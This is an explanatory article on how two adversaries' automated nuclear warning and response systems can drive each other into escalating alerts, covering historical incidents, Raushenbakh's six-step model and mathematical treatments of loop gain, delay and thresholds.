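# Feedback Instability Between Opposing Automated Warning and Response Systems

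## What it means for two alert systems to be coupled

Feedback instability between opposing warning and response systems occurs when two adversaries, each watching the other for signs of attack, drive each other to higher and higher readiness although neither has decided to attack. It can arise even between systems that behave well when tested separately, because one side's precautions look to the other much like preparations for an attack. Most of the literature concerns nuclear forces, since the United States and the Soviet Union built large networks of radars, satellites and command posts to watch one another. But the process requires only two parties that can see each other's actions and have rules for responding to them.

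The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem an early formal treatment in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the defense think tank RAND. He asked whether two rational players could compound small fears of attack into large ones. In 1983 the strategist Paul Bracken argued in a book on nuclear command that American and Soviet forces had in effect become one reactive system. Boris Raushenbakh, a Soviet control theorist, wrote in 1987 that joining two stable systems can produce an unstable one. His essay and a shortened version of Bracken's argument appear in *Breakthrough* (Gromyko and Hellman, 1988), a collection by Soviet and Western scholars. Later writers applied this concern to autonomous weapons and AI, often using the term "flash war" for a feared conflict in which opposing automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene.

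### From a sensor to the adversary's sensor

In April 1978 two Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles moved unusually close to the east coast of the United States. From there they could have hit bomber bases, command centers and Washington with very little warning. Bracken describes the response in his chapter of Gromyko and Hellman. The US Navy's underwater listening network tracked the submarines. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft to other fields, to let Moscow know it had noticed. Soviet satellites, or some other technical means, apparently picked up the change almost at once. The submarines soon returned to their usual stations farther out in the Atlantic.

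In this episode, the listening network and the people who interpreted its data were part of a *warning system*, the sensors, software and people that look for signs of an attack and report them. The approach of the submarines was a *danger sign*, which is anything one side's warning system identifies as possible preparation for attack, whether or not it is. The commanders, their standing rules and any software they used made up a *response system*, which turns a warning into a change of readiness or an action. The commanders changed the *alert level*, which is how ready a side keeps its forces.

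*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the steps between sensor and commander in the present American system, many of them automatic. Satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor, ground radars track objects in flight, and aircraft fill gaps in coverage. The data go to processing centers, where software searches for patterns such as a ballistic trajectory. The system generates an alert if the data exceed a preset threshold and, in the United States, at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The alert then goes to a command center, where officers compare it with other information before anyone decides on further action.

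Whoever sets such a threshold must trade off two errors. As Schelling (1980) notes in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, a rule that reduces one error increases the other. The two-sensor requirement eases the problem by screening out faults in a single instrument, but it protects much less against the process described here. When an adversary really has dispersed its bombers, every working sensor observing them will correctly report the dispersal, and only its meaning will be in doubt.

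Two alert systems have an *information coupling* when one detects and reacts to what the other does. Descriptions of one country's system usually stop at the decision to change readiness, but the change then becomes visible to the other side as crews start engines, aircraft take off, submarines leave port and radio traffic changes. In June 1980 a failed computer chip produced a false report of a Soviet missile attack, and about a hundred American bomber crews were ordered to start their engines. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, thinks it quite possible that the Soviet Union observed some of this. Bracken adds that each superpower could monitor the other's warning and intelligence systems, so a side might attract notice merely by watching more closely.

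### Open and closed loops

Suppose country B runs a routine test of its bomber engines. Country A's sensors pick up the heat, and A fuels some of its own bombers as a precaution. If B cannot see the fueling, it finishes its test, the danger sign disappears, and A stands down. This is an *open loop*, because A reacts to B but B does not see or react to A's reaction. If B instead has a satellite that can watch A's airfields, it sees bombers taking on fuel for no reason it knows of and puts its own crews on alert. A now sees manned aircraft as well as warm engines. This is a *closed loop*, in which each side reacts to the other's reactions and a signal can return to where it started.

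A closed loop can be harmless, because the returning signal can push a system back toward where it was. In 1978 the loop was apparently closed, since the Soviet side seems to have seen the American bombers disperse, and a withdrawal followed. The timing suggests a connection, but Bracken does not document the Soviet decision. The dangerous case is *positive feedback*, in which the returning signal pushes a system further in the direction it was already moving. Bracken remarks that the same dispersal during a crisis might have suggested that the bombers were preparing to launch. The reply would then have differed only because the Soviet side interpreted the same maneuver differently.

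How far positive feedback goes depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. In engineering, *loop gain* is the factor by which one full trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance. The alert fades if the disturbance shrinks with each trip, but if it grows, alert levels can keep rising without any new outside cause, which is called a *runaway*.

*Damping* is whatever lowers an alert level when no new sign of danger arrives. Some of it comes from crew fatigue and the cost of keeping aircraft aloft. Some also comes from officers who have seen many false alarms and expect the next one to be false, although they would be least likely to expect that in a crisis. *Delay* is the time between a change on one side and the other side's response. A slow response can help by giving people time to find out that what looked like aircraft on the radar were birds. But a side that sees the other's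 actions late may respond to a situation that has already ended, raising its alert just as its adversary is standing down.

Many responses are also easier to raise than to lower, so they work as a *ratchet*. Engineers call this kind of behavior hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history as well as its present input. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, gives a reason to expect a ratchet between two nuclear powers. While both are on extraordinary alert, each may deter the other, but the side that relaxes first exposes itself to an opponent who is still ready to strike. Both may therefore want to stand down but find no safe order in which to do it. Schelling wanted the two governments to work out a schedule for simultaneous relaxation before they needed one. Hysteresis can also help. Borning uses the word, alongside "stability", for the human checks that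 in calm periods probably allow the combined American and Soviet system to cope with a single mechanical or operator error, or perhaps even a few.

### Two meanings of "stability"

An engineer calls a system stable if a disturbance to it dies away. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, illustrates this with a pencil standing on its end and a round-bottomed dish. Both are in equilibrium, but a slight bump topples the pencil, while the dish wobbles and settles. Two opposing forces are stable if their alert levels return to normal after a stray danger sign.

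Strategists usually use "stability" to mean that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Hermann defines crisis stability as mutual confidence that both sides will continue to have very strong reasons not to begin a major attack, even in a sudden confrontation that gravely threatens their main interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) complains that governments seldom say what they mean by "strategic stability", which in its broadest sense covers peaceful relations in general. The main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review uses "stable" and related words 49 times, mostly in connection with reducing the incentive to strike first, but does not define them.

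The two meanings share a history, which may be why people confuse them. According to Wilson, Schelling had trained as a Keynesian macroeconomist, modeling how national income settles after a shock, and in 1958 he applied the same technique to two sides afraid of surprise attack. Other strategists then applied the word "stability" to plans they had already drawn up for protecting bombers and missiles. Wilson disputes a common view among historians of strategy that stability followed naturally from the logic of rational deterrence.

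Two coupled alert systems can be stable in a strategist's sense but not an engineer's, or the reverse. Suppose two countries keep their missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. Neither could profit from a first strike, so a strategist would call the balance stable. Yet if each has a rule of going one alert level higher than the other, alerts can climb to the maximum and stay there. If the two countries instead have exposed missiles and slow, cautious response systems, alert levels hardly move when a danger sign appears and soon return to normal, so an engineer would call the system stable. But whoever fired first could destroy the other's force, and one sufficiently convincing false report might start a war.

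Each kind of instability can also feed the other. Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* studies games that remain completely stable even though striking first carries an advantage. Under the usual logic, which the paper reconsiders, that advantage tempts a state to preempt only if war also seems likely enough. A rising alert level is evidence that war is likely. Two countries could therefore start with a tolerable first-strike advantage and lose stability in the strategist's sense because they had already lost it in the engineer's sense. Conversely, a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has good reason to respond quickly and strongly to every sign of danger, which raises the loop gain.

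A single measure may improve one kind of stability at the expense of the other. Schelling considered the objection that keeping some armed bombers permanently in the air would provoke the Soviet Union and cause false alarms there. He replied that a country with part of its force safely airborne has less need to act on ambiguous evidence, and that an adversary who knows this can be calmer too. This is a good argument about incentives, but the objection concerned signals. In April 1958, according to Wilson, US secretary of state John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake a related procedure for a real attack. Under that procedure, bombers would take off on early warning and wait for a further order before attacking. The same month, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described a scenario in which two bomber fleets meet over the Arctic and each concludes from seeing the other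 that war has begun. Keeping part of a force safely airborne gives both governments more reason to wait and check, but it does not remove that possibility.

### Automation that detects, advises and acts

Automation in a warning and response system can detect, advise or act. Automated detection picks a launch out of the background and raises an alarm. Automated advice estimates whether the alarm is genuine, computes where and when a missile will land, and presents options. Automated action changes something in the force without waiting for a person. Saltini and colleagues describe American nuclear command as relying heavily on software for detection and advice but reserving the decision to launch for people. Once a person gives the order, software can compose and transmit the messages at machine speed.

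An alert system can act on a warning without firing a weapon. In November 1979 an operator's mistake sent a false attack message through the American warning network, and by Bracken's account missile and submarine bases across the country automatically went to a higher level of alert. Most reviewers, including Borning, judged that the country was nowhere near launching its missiles. But a change of alert is already an output that the other side may see, so it can contribute to feedback between adversaries. Requiring a human to authorize every launch does not necessarily mean that a human must also authorize each earlier increase in readiness.

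Software that only advises can also weaken human control. Borning notes that as the volume of data grows and deadlines shorten, people have less time to check the computer's output. Planners now hope that AI will combine sensor data better, with fewer false alarms and quicker confirmation of real threats. US Strategic Command's 2025 posture statement called AI central to the modernization of nuclear command while keeping the final judgment with people. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer disturbances entering the loop, and quicker confirmation would shorten the delay around it. The shorter delay could be an improvement or not, depending on how each side uses the extra minutes.

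### Launch on warning

The pressure to automate is greatest under a policy of *launch on warning*, which means firing in retaliation on sensor evidence, before any warhead has landed. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after verifying that it took place. (Some writers use "launch under attack" as a synonym for launch on warning, others for a policy that waits for stronger confirmation.) Borning explains that launching early is attractive because accurate enemy missiles threaten even hardened silos. If a country fires in time, the incoming warheads hit empty silos.

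A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites can detect its burning motor within seconds of launch, and processed data follow within minutes, but the American warning radars that Borning describes detect the missile only about halfway through its flight. A government that waits for both kinds of sensor therefore has roughly 15 minutes to assess the report, decide, transmit the order and launch its own missiles. It has less time if the attack comes from a submarine near the coast. In June 1980, the officers on duty took a little over three minutes to cancel the alert, helped by displays that contradicted one another and by the absence of a crisis.

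Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a country can protect its ability to retaliate either by reacting before the attack arrives or by owning forces that survive it. Only the second lets it wait while someone checks the evidence. Borning thought that a country that adopted the first policy, launch on warning, would almost certainly activate it only during a crisis, when a mistaken warning is hardest to dismiss. The policy can be a response to the other side's deployments. The mathematician Linn Sennott reports in Gromyko and Hellman that the Soviet Union warned it might move to launch on warning because of NATO's Pershing missiles in Europe, whose short flight time left Moscow less time to decide. Raushenbakh described an extreme case, space-based weapons that would deliver their energy in a fraction of a second, too fast for any person to assess the situation and give an order.

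## The argument that two stable systems can be unstable together

Raushenbakh used space-based weapons as the main example in "Computer War", his essay in Gromyko and Hellman. He was a professor of mechanics and control in Moscow, had helped develop flight control for Soviet spacecraft, and belonged to the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace against the Nuclear Threat. When he wrote, the two governments were disputing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense program that President Ronald Reagan had announced in March 1983.

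The Soviet scientist's argument applies to any two systems that monitor each other and does not rely on data about SDI. Although he had obvious reasons to find fault with an American weapons program, a reader can check his argument with pencil and paper. Borning, an American computer scientist, similarly worried that a false alarm might activate the defense and, if the United States had connected it to its other strategic forces, start escalating alerts on both sides.

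### Flawless machines and imperfect models

Raushenbakh assumes that the hardware never fails and the software contains no mistakes, though he admits this is improbable. This excludes the causes that people who worry about accidental nuclear war usually have in mind. The only errors left are planning errors, which occur because neither side knows enough about the other.

Each side keeps its design secret, so side A's programmers have to give their computers a model of side B's system rather than the facts, and parts of that model will be imprecise or false. Raushenbakh calls this a "lack of concordance" between the two sides' software. He thinks nobody can remove it the way they could replace a bad chip or correct a faulty line of code.

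A program can meet its specification exactly and still produce a false result. On October 5, 1960, the American warning system indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. Borning points out that mathematically proving that the program met its specification would not have helped, since nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification. The moon behaves predictably, so engineers can allow for it after the mistake. An adversary's reaction to an alert is harder to specify because the adversary conceals it and can change it.

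### The six-step scale

Raushenbakh also assumes that each side can detect the preparations the other makes just before using its weapons, and that neither will start a nuclear war over the first few signs of them. If A detects B preparing, A makes similar preparations but does not attack, since it may have misread what B is doing. A's designers therefore make the response depend on how many danger signs are present at the same time. Raushenbakh illustrates this with a scale on which six signs mean war.

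| Danger signs present at once | Side A's response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch more closely, for example by switching on extra tracking systems |
| 2 | Begin fairly slow support work that makes the system ready for action |
| 3 | Go to intermediate readiness |
| 4 | Go to full readiness |
| 5 | Take non-nuclear military action, such as destroying some of B's satellites |
| 6 | Begin nuclear war |

A also moves back down the scale, cancelling measures if the signs that triggered them disappear or if it reclassifies those signs as a rare natural event. Raushenbakh calls A stable because small disturbances produce small responses and A returns to its initial state when the disturbances end. On its own, the design looks sensible because several steps separate a stray signal from a war. He expects B's designers to build something similar. Real programs would be more complicated and might use a different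 number of signs, but he thinks they would all have to increase the response gradually.

### Cutting the loop and closing it

In Raushenbakh's diagram, one arrow represents danger signs passing from B to A, and another represents those passing from A to B. He first cuts the second arrow at a point labeled C, which opens the loop. If A wrongly classifies a minor malfunction or a test in B as preparation to attack, it moves up the scale, but it returns to ordinary observation once the false signs disappear.

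He then restores the connection at C and introduces a signal, G, that has nothing to do with B, such as a chance event in space that A wrongly classifies as a danger sign. A takes the first step on its scale. B detects this and responds in kind, so A now detects two danger signs, G and B's response, and takes another step. B's level of alarm then rises too. Raushenbakh concludes that the exchange eventually leads to nuclear war, although neither side planned an attack and both systems worked as their designers intended.

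The two cases differ in their disturbances as well as in the connection at C. In the open loop the disturbance begins inside B and then stops, while in the closed loop it comes from outside and Raushenbakh never says that it stops. A fairer comparison would apply the same disturbance to both.

### The climb in whole numbers

Suppose each side goes to the step that matches the number of signs it sees, and each step it takes shows the other side exactly one sign. G counts as one sign and persists. If the connection is cut at C, A goes to step one, stays there while G lasts, and then returns to zero.

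If the connection is intact, A goes to step one, B sees one sign, and B also goes to step one. A now sees two signs and moves to step two. B follows, which gives A three signs. Each round trip from A to B and back adds one sign, so A climbs from one sign to six in five round trips. The fourth trip takes A to step five, where it destroys some of B's satellites, and from then on B is reacting to a real attack rather than a misunderstanding.

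If G ends when both sides are at step three, A still detects three signs, all from B, and B detects three signs, all from A. The levels stop rising but do not fall, even though each side's rule lowers its alert as readily as it raises it. Without any outside signal, both sides can remain at zero or at any higher step, depending on what happened earlier. Even if G lasts only long enough for B to respond once, both sides stay at step one indefinitely.

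The same loop can also bring both sides down. If someone on side A overrode the rule and went down to step two, B would see only two signs and would follow. A would then see two signs and have no reason to go back up. But neither side would go down first by following the rule.

The outcome also depends on how much each side shows. Suppose each side can detect only every second step the other takes. If only the even-numbered steps are visible, B does not see A's first step, and the climb stops there. If only the odd-numbered steps are visible, B sees A's first step and takes its own, which moves A to step two. B cannot see that move, so it stays at step one and the climb stops.

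More visible responses make the climb accelerate. If each of B's steps shows A two signs, perhaps because one movement of aircraft produces both engine heat and radio traffic, A's count rises from one sign to three and then to seven, passing the top of the scale in two round trips. Once B has first responded, the climb continues even if G disappears. Raushenbakh calls the process "explosive", which fits this version better than the steady climb of one sign per trip. The climb stalls when the loop gain is below one, is steady at one and accelerates above one.

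### How secrecy turns a reaction into a danger sign

A would not climb if it recognized B's response as a reaction to its own alert. If A knew that B always takes one step for each step it sees, A could predict B's response, subtract it from the total and count only G, so it would stay at step one. Because B keeps its rule secret, A's software counts the response as a new sign, in effect treating the result of A's own behavior as independent evidence of what B intends.

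The editors' overview in Gromyko and Hellman argues that, because of secrecy, neither system can know exactly what the other is doing, so each must raise its readiness in response to anything that might be a danger signal. This explains why a cautious designer might choose such a rule, but it does not mean that every designer has to.

Complete openness might not solve the problem either. If B knew that A ignored the expected response, B could hide the first stage of a real attack inside it. A might therefore keep counting B's response as a sign of attack even if it knew B's rule perfectly. Secrecy, which Raushenbakh treats as the source of the danger, does make a reaction much harder to recognize. But part of the difficulty is that preparations for defense and for attack can look the same, and disclosing the software would not change that.

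### The all-or-nothing trigger

An obvious remedy is to design at least one system to ignore minor signs. Suppose B responds one step lower than the number of signs it sees. If G counts as one sign, A goes to step one, B does nothing and the climb never begins. But if G counts as two signs, A starts at step two and B goes to step one, which gives A three signs. A reaches step six after four round trips. B's tolerance protects both sides from a single false sign, but not from a larger disturbance or two overlapping false signs.

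Raushenbakh considers the extreme version of this remedy, in which the system does not respond to the other side's preparations but launches a nuclear attack as soon as it judges that the other side is attacking. Engineers call this all-or-nothing response "bang-bang control". A simple thermostat, for example, switches a heater fully on or off. Since the system takes no intermediate steps, the other side has nothing to react to.

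His objection is that someone has to choose the threshold. Suppose A's designers know that a certain kind of attack produces five signs, and the computer detects three or four of them. B may be attacking while concealing the others, or A's model may be wrong about what B's attack would look like. On Raushenbakh's account, A should fire in either case. But the missing signs may also mean that there is no attack, and then firing would start a war by mistake. The designers have to settle the question in software, probably years before the situation arises, with incomplete knowledge.

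Decoys make the choice harder. B may launch false targets that exaggerate the signs of an attack, hoping to undermine A's deterrent. A's designers must then find more signs that distinguish real targets from false ones. Raushenbakh expects this to make the incoming information much more uncertain and a dangerous response more likely, either failing to retaliate against a real attack or responding to one that never happened.

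This is a good objection to the trigger, but it is separate from the feedback argument. Either of two all-or-nothing systems might make a single catastrophic mistake, but they do not escalate each other step by step. The designers face the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, with no intermediate steps during which anyone might discover the error.

Raushenbakh adds that real software would probably combine graded and all-or-nothing responses, and that this "in no way invalidates the conclusions". He refers to an analysis but does not present it, and the claim seems too broad. If A follows the six-step scale and B ignores everything short of an apparent attack, B does not respond to A's early steps, so the two sides do not drive each other up from low levels of alert. But B then has to rely on a single threshold. The danger of this depends partly on B's weapons, since a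 country whose forces can survive an attack, as Schelling argued, has less need to act on three signs out of five.

### When the argument holds

Raushenbakh writes that joining two stable systems "frequently" produces an unstable one, and cites a textbook on feedback control. The editors' overview drops "frequently" and simply calls the combination unstable. But a microphone and a loudspeaker in the same room howl only when the volume is high enough. Likewise, the whole-number example ends in war or stalls at the first step, depending on what the two sides can see. Raushenbakh has shown that two stable systems can be unstable together, but not that the American and Soviet systems were.

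His result applies only if each side can detect enough of the other's steps and adds the signs together much as the scale does. An experienced officer might give little weight to extra radar activity that has an innocent explanation, and would not treat several such precautions as almost the same as an attack. But an officer who does not realize that one aircraft movement produced several of the signs might give them too much weight.

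The argument also needs a response at nearly every step. Bracken's chapter gives a reason nuclear forces might respond to small threats that a conventional army could ignore. An army can lose part of its force and keep fighting, but in a nuclear confrontation a single submarine might destroy many of the other side's bombers or kill its national leaders. Commanders therefore try to manage every small threat centrally, relying on immediate warning and prearranged reactions. This makes responses at low levels of alert more plausible, but it does not show that each one would produce another on the opposing side.

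Raushenbakh largely leaves people out of his account because he thinks political and military leaders would have no time to intervene. This was a reasonable concern about SDI, which according to Borning would have had to attack enemy missiles within about 90 seconds of detecting their launch. Borning also reports that James Abrahamson, the general in charge of the program, suggested putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. That would reduce the risk of accidental activation in peacetime, but it would remove human checks when the two sides were most suspicious of each other.

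The assumption that officers have no time to intervene is less convincing near the bottom of the scale. Raushenbakh describes the second step as involving fairly slow support work. Officers on both sides might have time to notice that the other side's actions kept following their own, and could decide to wait or ask for an explanation, though they might fail to do so, especially in a crisis. The whole-number example does not depend on computers, since officials who followed the same rules exactly would climb the scale in the same way, but more slowly. Bracken points out that in 1914 the European armies mobilized much as planned, without any accident in the usual sense, and their alerts reinforced one another. The comparison is imperfect because the governments of 1914 had a real quarrel and were not responding to a false signal, but it shows that well-functioning organizations can push one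 another toward war without automation.

### Why adversaries cannot test their systems together

Engineers who connect two systems normally test them together to see whether a disturbance dies out. Raushenbakh notes that adversaries cannot do this properly. Each side designs and debugs its system in secret, so the two systems first operate together when both are already on duty, and their first real test may be a conflict.

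Borning makes a similar point about the American and Soviet command systems of the 1980s, which, as far as the public knew in 1987, had never operated while both sides were on high alert. The United States had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of consultation in its warning procedure, which would bring in the president. Borning considered complete testing of the systems unacceptably dangerous because it would have required many periods of great tension.

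A simulation is a poor substitute, because A has to represent B with the same imperfect model that caused the problem. Suppose A's designers believe that B's satellites can detect only A's odd-numbered steps. In their simulation, B responds to A's first step but misses the second, so the climb stops and the design passes, however many times they run it. If B's satellites can detect every step, the real systems continue to six.

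Even joint testing would have limits. The American space shuttle had four main flight computers running the same software, all controlled by one organization that took great care over reliability. Borning describes how a correction to an earlier timing error created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronize properly when switched on. The problem delayed the first launch at the last minute. Two adversaries would face the same risk whenever either changed its software, and a test they had passed together might no longer apply.

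They would also have good reasons to refuse such a test. It could show B which signs A counts and how many A needs before it acts, and B could use this knowledge to conceal an attack or build better decoys. More modestly, the two sides could exchange some information without revealing their whole designs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about their use of military systems with machine-learning features. Such exchanges might correct some serious errors in each side's model of the other, but they would not show whether the two systems, once connected, would settle down after a false alarm.

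## Mathematical models of gain, delay and thresholds

The simplest mathematical model of two coupled alert systems follows side A's alert level from one trip around the loop to the next. Let G be a false danger sign that starts the process and persists, such as a sensor fault that nobody has diagnosed. B raises its alert level by some multiple of A's, and A reacts to B in the same way. The loop gain L is the product of the two multiples. On each round trip:

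A's next level = G + L × (A's present level)

A starts at G. After one trip its level is G + LG, after two trips it is G + LG + L²G, and so on. If L is below 1, each added term is smaller than the one before, and the total approaches G/(1 − L). If L is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

The table uses G = 1 and a scale on which level 6 means war.

| Each side's reaction to the other | Loop gain L | A's alert level |
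|---|---|---|
| B cannot see A (open loop) | 0 | Stays at 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Approaches 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | Approaches about 5.3 |
| 0.913 | 5/6 | Approaches 6 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | Passes 6 on the third round trip |

A mathematically stable loop can still amplify a small false signal enough to start a war. When each side reacts at 0.9 of the other's alarm level, both under-react slightly and the loop is stable, yet A's alarm rises to more than five times the level that the false signal alone would have caused. At 0.92 the loop would still be stable, but A's level would approach 6.5, which is high enough to start a war.

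To stay below a threshold T, the two sides need a loop gain L of less than 1 − G/T, where G is the size of the false sign. With T = 6, L can be up to 0.83 if the false sign has size 1, but only up to 0.5 if it has size 3. A small increase in L has a much larger effect when L is close to 1. Raising L from 0.25 to 0.30 moves A's final level from 1.33 to 1.43, while raising it from 0.81 to 0.86 moves the level from 5.3 to 7.1.

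Since L is the product of the two sides' gains, a low gain on one side can offset a high gain on the other. If A's gain is 1.6 and B's is 0.5, L is 0.8 and the loop is stable, even though A overreacts to every signal it detects.

### The small-gain theorem

In 1966 the control theorist George Zames proved a much more general version of this rule, the small-gain theorem. It applies to two systems that are each stable alone, even if they are nonlinear or change over time. The gain of each system is the largest factor by which it can magnify any signal. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the connected loop is stable, meaning that a limited disturbance produces a limited response.

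The theorem would be useful to adversaries who keep their designs secret, because it requires only an upper limit on how strongly each side reacts. But a limited response may still be too large, as it nearly was in the loop with L = 0.81.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a product above 1 does not prove that a loop is unstable. The theorem counts the size of a reaction but not its direction. Suppose A raises its alert by two steps for each step B takes, but B backs off by two steps for each step A takes, somewhat as the Soviet submarines apparently did in 1978. The product of the gains is 4. But if both sides adjust smoothly and without delay, a false sign of size 1 leaves A at 0.2, lower than the 1 it would reach if B did not react. The theorem also combines the worst cases for the two sides, which may never occur together. For example, A might react most strongly to a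 slow buildup and B to a sudden movement.

Adding a third country can make a stable arrangement unstable. Suppose three rivals each set their alert level at 0.6 times the sum of the other two countries' levels. Any two of them alone have a loop gain of 0.36, and their alerts die away quickly. But if all three start at level 1, the other two levels add up to 2 for each country, so each goes to 1.2, then to 1.44, and keeps rising. Three governments could therefore find every pair of their systems stable and still face a runaway when all three interact.

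### Richardson's equations

Models of opponents who react to each other are older than nuclear weapons. The British scientist Lewis Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, described an arms race with a pair of equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give them as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

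dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their rates of change. The reaction terms, ky and lx, represent how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The damping terms, ax and by, represent the burden of each country's own arms. The constants g and h represent hostility that does not depend on the other side's arms.

The arms race settles down if ab is greater than kl, meaning that restraint outweighs mutual fear. This is the same condition as before, since the loop gain here is kl/ab. If h is zero, the settled levels are x = gb/(ab − kl) and y = gl/(ab − kl).

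If a = b = 1, g = 1 and h = 0, only the first country has a grievance. With k = l = 0.8, the first country settles at 2.78 and the second at 2.22, and all of the second country's weapons are a reaction to the first's. With k = l = 1.1, kl is 1.21 and the arms race is unstable. The formula then gives a negative level of armament, which neither country can reach, and both levels instead keep rising, eventually doubling about every seven units of time.

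The algebra is the same whether time is measured in years or minutes, but the terms mean different things. In an arms race, damping comes from taxpayers and competing claims on the budget. In an alert, crew fatigue and operating costs take hours to have much effect, so in the first ten minutes a and b may consist almost entirely of officers' doubts about the alarm. If nobody doubts the alarm, ab is close to zero and even weak reactions can produce a runaway.

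Richardson's arms race model treats hostility as constant. In a model of opposing warning systems, an irregular series of faults, exercises and misread radar returns replaces that constant. Alert levels also have a maximum, whereas a country can keep buying weapons for decades, so runaway escalation would quickly take both sides to the highest alert level and leave them there.

Richardson wrote his equations for arms races, and he believed that people act on fixed traditions and mechanical instincts. This describes a cabinet debating a defense budget poorly, but it fits software that applies a fixed rule to sensor data rather well. In that respect, the equations may suit automated alerts better than arms races.

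Researchers still apply Richardson's equations to arms races. In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) started from a 1984 computer version of the equations and added budgets, production lines, skilled scientists and access to components. Their two imaginary countries, a leading power and a rising one, built up autonomous weapons in most simulation runs. The exception was when the leader kept a strong economy and the rising country could not develop advanced systems. This is some evidence about why countries might buy such weapons, but the model omits military engagements, diplomacy and how the weapons would react to each other once deployed.

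### What delay does

Faria and Martynyuk model countries that react late. In their equations, the rate at which each country changes its level depends on both countries' levels τ time units earlier. They delay both the damping and reaction terms, so a country responds late to its own level as well as to its opponent's.

With no delay, the levels settle whenever ab exceeds kl. With a delay they settle only if τ is below a critical value. Writing D for ab − kl:

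critical delay = π × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)] / (4D)

In the example with a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.8, D is 0.36 and the critical delay is about 0.87, or 52 seconds if one unit of time is a minute. The mathematician Hill had earlier analyzed the same equations and put the limit three times higher, at 2.6 minutes in this example. If Faria and Martynyuk are right, a designer who relied on Hill's result and accepted a two-minute delay would have built an unstable loop.

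Beyond the critical delay, the levels swing above and below the point where they would otherwise have settled, with A rising as B falls. At the critical delay, one full cycle takes four times the delay, or about three and a half minutes in the example. Lengthening the delay further does not restore stability.

In the basic equations these swings grow without limit. Faria and Martynyuk also study a version in which hostility changes as arsenals grow. If hostility levels off when arsenals are large, the swings can settle into a repeating cycle, which they call a "soft" crisis. If hostility accelerates and the delay is near its critical value, a disturbance can push the countries away from balance altogether, which they call a "hard" crisis. The mathematics is sound under their assumptions, but Faria and Martynyuk offer no data on which outcome is more likely.

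They also conclude that there is a reaction time "beyond which peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". This claim is too strong, because the result depends on which terms in the model are delayed.

Suppose that A learns of B's level late but responds to its own level at once, and B does the same. A disturbance that grows or shrinks like e^(λt), where a positive λ means growth, must then satisfy

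(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl × e^(−2λτ)

If λ is positive, the left side is greater than ab and the right side is less than kl. When ab exceeds kl, the two sides cannot be equal, so no disturbance can grow, however long the delay. Comparing magnitudes in the same way rules out growing oscillations.

If kl exceeds ab, the runaway continues, but delay slows it because each side reacts to its opponent's earlier, lower level. With k = l = 1.1, the levels double about every 7 units of time without a delay, every 14 with a delay of 1, and every 44 with a delay of 5.

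When only the damping is delayed, the loop in the example with k = l = 0.8 becomes unstable at a delay of about 1.07, and both sides now rise and fall together.

| Delayed terms | Result when a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| None | Levels settle |
| Reaction terms only | Levels settle, whatever the delay |
| Damping terms only | Growing swings beyond a delay of 1.07, with both sides high at the same time |
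| Both | Growing swings beyond a delay of 0.87, with one side high while the other is low |

Damping is therefore the more important place to look for harmful delay. Even a country with no opponent would oscillate out of control if its own damping were delayed long enough. Faria and Martynyuk make the related observation that most other methods for proving stability rely on undelayed damping to control the effect of delays elsewhere.

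Real alert systems probably combine immediate and delayed damping. Fatigue affects a crew directly, without anyone having to report it, but a decision to stand down may wait for a second sensor, a meeting of senior officers and an order to the bases. If governments automated their reactions to the other side but left standing down to a slow committee, they would move toward the case in which only the damping is delayed and both forces peak together.

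Speed also matters in a stable loop, because most false signs are temporary. Suppose L is 0.81 and a false sign of size 1 disappears after ten minutes. If a round trip takes five minutes, A completes two trips and reaches about 2.5 before the sign disappears. If a round trip takes one minute, A completes ten trips and reaches 4.7, even though the sides react no more strongly. With L = 1.44, A passes level 6 after three round trips, which would take three hours if each took an hour and half a minute if each took ten seconds.

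### Thresholds and ratchets

So far each side has reacted in proportion to what it sees. Suppose instead that each side has a threshold of 2. It stays at level 0 while it sees a level below the threshold and goes to level 4 otherwise. A false sign of size 1 has no effect, but one of size 2 sends A to 4, which sends B to 4, and both stay there after the sign disappears because each still sees the other at 4.

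No single value of L describes this pair. Engineers who tested it with small signals would measure a gain of zero and might conclude that it was very safe. The danger appears only when a disturbance reaches the threshold, where a slight difference in the evidence determines whether both forces stay at rest or go to high alert.

With a ratchet, danger can build up over several incidents. Suppose each side raises its level by half of any increase in the other's and ignores decreases. The loop gain is then 0.25, and a brief false alarm eventually raises A's level by 1.33. If A returns to normal before each new false alarm, its level never exceeds 1.33. If it never comes down, each alarm adds another 1.33, and the fifth takes it to 6.67, past the fatal threshold.

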